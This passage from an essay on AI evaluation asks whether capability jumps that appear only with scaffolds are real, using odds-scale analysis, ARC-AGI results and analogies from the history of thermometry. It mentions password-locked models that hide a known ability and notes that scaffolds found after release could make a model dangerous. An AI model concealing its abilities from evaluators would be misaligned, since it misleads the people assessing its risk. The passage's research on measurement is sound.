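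Premise 2 is hard to test because nobody runs a model with no software at all, so "on its own" means "with as little help as the tester could arrange". Even ARC-AGI-3's minimal prompt includes a notice that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn, which gives the model a simple memory. A company may also run hidden tools behind its paid interface.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. If the same scaffold helps the new model much more than the old one, something about the new model must explain the larger gain, because both models had the scaffold.

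### Three views of where a capability belongs

Another view is that capability belongs to the model and its tools as one system. Employers and attackers care about what a model can do with the software they have. Reynolds points out that notebooks and calculators make people more capable rather than "fake smart". On this view, a jump that depends on tools is real if the combined system can do something no earlier system could.

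The system view needs some restriction on what the tools may contain. ARC Prize has released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human moves, and nobody would call that a breakthrough in AI. Requiring success on new games would exclude this scaffold, but not a program that a person designed for games of this kind, and the system view would credit that person's work to the AI.

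Another possibility is that capability is a potential in the model that tools bring out, just as salt is soluble even in a dry jar. On this view, Opus 4.6's earlier zero was misleading, because its 97.1% shows that neither reading the screen nor the format of the replies had prevented it from playing that game. A jump seen only with tools can then be a real jump in the model's potential. But this view requires a way to distinguish help that reveals an ability from help that supplies it.

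On the deflationary view, the model jumped in one setup and not in the other, and there is no further fact about whether its capability jumped. Gregory Lewis considers this view in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* but does not adopt it. If every measure were just a convention, no definition could be worse than another. But defining the happiness of a childhood as proportional to the money spent on birthday presents would clearly be a mistake, even though nobody can say exactly what a happy childhood is. Some measures also predict results better than others. Football statistics, for example, can get better at predicting wins without ever capturing what makes a good footballer.

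The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. A setup that discards a model's reasoning after every move is a worse test of problem solving than one that keeps it, but a strict deflationist couldn't say so. Lewis's examples show that some measures are bad, but not that one measure must be right, so in some cases nothing may settle whether a tool-dependent jump was large or small.

### A two-by-two test

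To find out how much a jump depends on tools, evaluators can test the old and new models both with and without the same scaffold. Suppose they get these results:

| | Alone | With the scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 24% | 19 points |
| New model | 17% | 56% | 39 points |
| Gain from the new model | 12 points | 32 points | |

The new model adds 12 points in one setting and 32 in the other, so most of its advantage seems to depend on the scaffold. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, give a different picture:

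| | Alone | With the scaffold | Scaffold multiplies odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.053 | 0.316 | 6.0 |
| New model | 0.205 | 1.273 | 6.2 |
| New model multiplies odds by | 3.9 | 4.0 | |

The new model raises the odds of success about fourfold with or without the scaffold, and the scaffold raises them about sixfold for either model. The jump appears to depend on tools because it is measured in percentage points, and the same proportional change in odds adds more points near 50% than near 0%.

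The choice of scale also affects how much of the gain is attributed to the new model. The score rises by 51 points from the old model alone to the new model with the scaffold. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 12 of those points, or 24%. If the scaffold is added first, the model accounts for 32 points, or 63%. On a log-odds scale, the model's share is about 44% in either order.

*When the harness decides success* (2026) uses a similar method to divide the gap between ARC-AGI-3's two setups for one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It changes one feature of the software at a time and calculates each change's share of the total gain. The shares add up to 100%, but they may depend on the order of the changes. For example, an instruction to take notes probably matters more to a model that can't see its earlier reasoning.

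Reynolds suggests subtracting a system's score without a scaffold from its score with one. If a system scores 90% with a scaffold it relies on too heavily and 45% without it, Reynolds counts 45% as capability and the other 45 points as "scaffold-dependence". By this measure, the new model in the example above would be about twice as dependent as the old one (39 points against 19), although the scaffold multiplies both models' odds of success by almost the same factor.

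Odds aren't the one correct scale either. The rises from 5% to 17% and from 24% to 56% cover separate parts of the scale, so an order-preserving rescaling can make either one larger. But such a rescaling can't change whether a score rose, fell or stayed the same. If the new model had also scored exactly 5% alone but 56% with the scaffold, it would show a gain only with the scaffold on every scale. The same would be true if it did worse than the old model without the scaffold and better with it. Two scores of 0% are much weaker evidence, because the models may have different success rates that are both too low to show up in the test.

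Chance also affects this comparison. If each figure came from a separate set of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the factor by which the new model raises the odds of success would run from about 1.4 to 11 without the scaffold and from about 2.2 to 7.4 with it. The model's effect could therefore be the same with and without the scaffold, or considerably larger or smaller with it.

### ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, is a set of puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For years language models did badly at this. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 when researchers simply asked it for answers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-4o scored 9% on the public test tasks and 5% on the semi-private ones.

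In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt got GPT-4o to 50% on 100 of the public ARC-AGI tasks with a kind of program search, described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 short programs, each an attempt to express the rule. Greenblatt's software ran them on the example pairs, picked the 12 most promising and had GPT-4o write about 3,000 corrections. It then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that got every example right. The corrections raised the score from 37% to 50%.

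The search also needed about six days of human work, including writing careful examples of reasoning and finding better ways to show the grids as text. GPT-4o still did a substantial part of the work, even if one could say that a person solved the general problem. Greenblatt notes that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work, so the model's guesses must already have been fairly close.

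On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". Greenblatt's 50% comes from a different set of tasks and allowed three answers per puzzle, so it isn't directly comparable. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, give a score for the same method on the semi-private set, which allows a better comparison:

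| Semi-private tasks | Without program search | With program search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 43% |
| o3 preview | 75.7% | No result |

Here the jump is larger without tools, which is nearly the reverse of a jump seen only with them. Without the search, the score rises by 71 points from GPT-4o to o3, and the odds of success rise about 59-fold. Compared with GPT-4o *with* the search, o3 scores 33 points higher and its odds are about four times as high. Another scaffolded entry, by Jeremy Berman, had reached 53.6% before o3 appeared. The best system therefore improved much less suddenly than the models did without scaffolds, because scaffolds had already closed part of the gap.

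The missing fourth cell would show whether o3 also gained from the search. In June, Greenblatt made a forecast for a similar case, a next-generation model with much better basic vision. The forecast gave the same method a 60% chance of taking such a model past typical online workers, who might score around 70%, and a 30% chance of taking it to 85%.

Even testing o3 with the search might not settle much, because no score can exceed 100%. o3 could lead GPT-4o by at most 57 points with the search, compared with 71 points without it. If the search multiplied o3's odds of solving a puzzle by as much as it did GPT-4o's, o3 would score about 98%, and a few faulty puzzles or unlucky misses could then hide a real difference.

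The cell for o3 "without program search" is doubtful too. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The 75.7% score also used six samples per puzzle. ARC Prize guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning in words instead of through Python programs. If so, the search had moved from the scaffold into the model. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. At its medium setting, it scored 53% on the semi-private tasks (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), only ten points above GPT-4o with Greenblatt's search.

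ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the test, comes closer to filling all four cells. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) describes a scaffold by the company Poetiq with which Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 31% to 54%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) lists GPT-5.2 at 43.3% without a scaffold, at high reasoning effort. Poetiq reported 75% with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, but at a higher effort setting and not on the official semi-private tasks.

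These results don't show that GPT-5.2's advantage over Gemini depended on the scaffold. Based on the reported scores, GPT-5.2's odds of success were 1.7 times Gemini's without the scaffold and 2.6 times with it. But Land's system scored about three points higher on public tasks than on semi-private ones, and subtracting three points from Poetiq's 75% lowers the second ratio to about 2.2. The extra reasoning effort could account for the remaining difference from 1.7.

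### When the jump happened

Suppose a company finishes a model in January 2025, and in January 2026 someone publishes a scaffold that raises its score from 20% to 60%. The date of the jump depends on where one thinks the capability belongs:

| View | When the jump happened |
|---|---|
| Capability belongs to the model alone | It hasn't, until a model scores 60% without the scaffold |
| It belongs to the whole system | January 2026 |
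| It belongs to the model as a potential | By January 2025, although nobody knew |
| There are only separate measurements | January 2026 for scores with the scaffold, with no date for capability itself |

For ARC-AGI-1, such dates can be years apart. If we count only models without special scaffolds, AI could first solve about half of the puzzles in December 2024. On the system view, Greenblatt's search reached that level in June 2024, and the date could be as early as 2020. Chollet and colleagues report that the combined entries from that year's competition, which relied on brute-force search and no language model, would have solved 49% of the private tasks. On the potential view, GPT-4o's share of Greenblatt's result dates from its training, before June 2024, and an older model might have done as well if anyone had tried the search on it.

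Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying in advance whether they are predicting when any public system will first score 60% or when a model will first do so in a particular fixed setup. Each event has a clear date, whether or not tool-assisted jumps count as real, though the two dates may differ. If a better scaffold appears partway through, the best way to avoid a false jump is to test older models with it too, much as statistical agencies revise past figures when they change a method. This is impossible once companies retire the older models.

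If a scaffold could make a model dangerous, people who assess risks need to consider both the date of the model's release and the date someone finds the scaffold. The potential for harm exists from release, but an attacker still has to find the scaffold. The safety margin set at release therefore has to allow for later discoveries, especially if the developer has published the model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies.

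The gap between what people get from existing models and what they could get with better methods is often called an overhang. When someone finds a better method, part of the overhang can disappear at once, and several models may improve on the same day without further training. Such jumps are hard to predict from past scores, even when those scores have risen smoothly.

An overhang can be expressed in model generations. In the two-by-two example, a new model multiplies the odds by about four and the scaffold multiplies them by about six, so the scaffold improves the odds as much as about 1.3 generations of new models (ln 6 / ln 4). If a generation takes a year, the old model had an overhang of about 15 months on that task. For ARC-AGI-1, the overhang was about six months by a rougher measure. GPT-4o scored in the 40s, in percent, with Greenblatt's search in June 2024, o1-preview scored only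 18% without a scaffold in September, and o3 passed 43% in December.

It isn't clear whether overhangs are growing. Companies move on to the next model before anyone has fully explored the last one, which should leave more of each model's abilities undiscovered. But they also now train models heavily by rewarding success, which should bring out many of the abilities that are easy to elicit. That training works best where a computer can check the answer, so the largest overhangs may be in work that is hard to check automatically, where they are also hardest to measure. One useful check is whether the best model from a year ago can match today's models when given today's best scaffold.

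### Thermometers and microscopes

Physicists and philosophers have long argued over whether different instruments measure the same thing. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman defended a view later called operationalism, which holds that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Measuring a field with a rod and measuring the distance to a star with light are different operations, so Bridgman thought that, strictly speaking, they involve different concepts of length. In his view, we may use one word for both only because the results agree where both methods work.

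A strict operationalist would say that a model's capability with a scaffold and its capability without one are different quantities. This view prevents people from carelessly plotting the two on one line. But it also implies that every change of prompt creates a new capability, and that no new test could measure an existing capability better than an old test did.

Perrier comes close to Bridgman in holding that what counts as an AI capability depends on how we measure it. But Perrier separates an instrument's indication, such as a raw benchmark score, from a measurement outcome, which researchers infer from the indication using a statistical model. This distinction allows researchers to correct for a misleading score. In the two-by-two example, the four percentages are indications, and the fourfold rise in odds is an outcome that depends on accepting the odds scale.

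In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we have reason to trust what an instrument shows when a very different instrument shows the same thing. Electron microscopes show small dense bodies in blood platelets, and a fluorescence microscope, which works on quite different physical principles, shows the same bodies in the same places. Hacking took this as evidence that the electron microscope doesn't create the bodies, because he thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated processes kept producing the same false pattern.

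Agreement between benchmarks is much weaker evidence of a real jump if they share a source of error. Suppose each of two tests has a 20% chance of showing a false jump for a new model. If their errors are independent, both will show one only 4% of the time. If the errors always have the same cause, both will show one 20% of the time, and the second test adds no evidence.

AI benchmarks share many possible causes of error. They often use the same kinds of tasks, mainly coding and mathematics, and sometimes the same scaffolds. Companies also train models on similar tasks. Lewis adds that people design and choose benchmarks to separate the current leading models, so the tests aren't independent of the models either. If two benchmarks show a jump after switching to the same new scaffold, they provide little more evidence than one benchmark would.

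Agreement would be more convincing if separate teams had written the tasks and built the scaffolds, and if some of the evidence came from something other than tests. Disagreement can also be informative. When o1 came out, ARC Prize noted that the model's ARC-AGI scores were modest compared with its results in mathematics and programming contests. That suggests a jump in some kinds of reasoning that didn't extend equally to unfamiliar puzzles.

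Hacking's argument also relied on objects whose structure people already knew. Technicians draw a labeled grid, shrink it photographically and put it under a microscope, so they know what a good instrument should show. The nearest equivalent in AI is a password-locked model, whose hidden ability researchers already know, but it can't show what a new leading model can do.

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists improved thermometers before they had a good theory of temperature. Thermometers filled with different liquids agree at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers set them to agree there, but they differ in between. When mercury reads 50 degrees, alcohol reads about 44. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, scientists would already have needed a thermometer they knew was right.

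In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when details of their construction changed. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. This ruled out mercury as a reliable standard at those temperatures, though it didn't prove that air gave the true temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat, and scientists could use his definition to correct the air thermometer.

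Evaluators could apply Regnault's test to a tool-dependent jump without first deciding what capability is. They would keep the same two models and the same kinds of tools, then change details that shouldn't matter, such as the prompt wording, the particular tasks and the team that builds the scaffold. If the new model's advantage stays about the same, the jump is at least a stable fact about the models when they use tools of that kind. The early ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds would have done badly on this test, since the same scaffold could raise a model's score from 0% to 97% on one game and leave it at 0% on another.

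Lewis doubts that AI measurement will develop as thermometry did. Thermometer liquids expanded nearly evenly, so their scales differed only modestly, whereas one AI measure can show a straight line where another shows an exponential curve. AI researchers also have few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water. But they have some advantages over psychologists. A model doesn't get tired, and researchers can reset it and rerun the same test with only one part of the setup changed.
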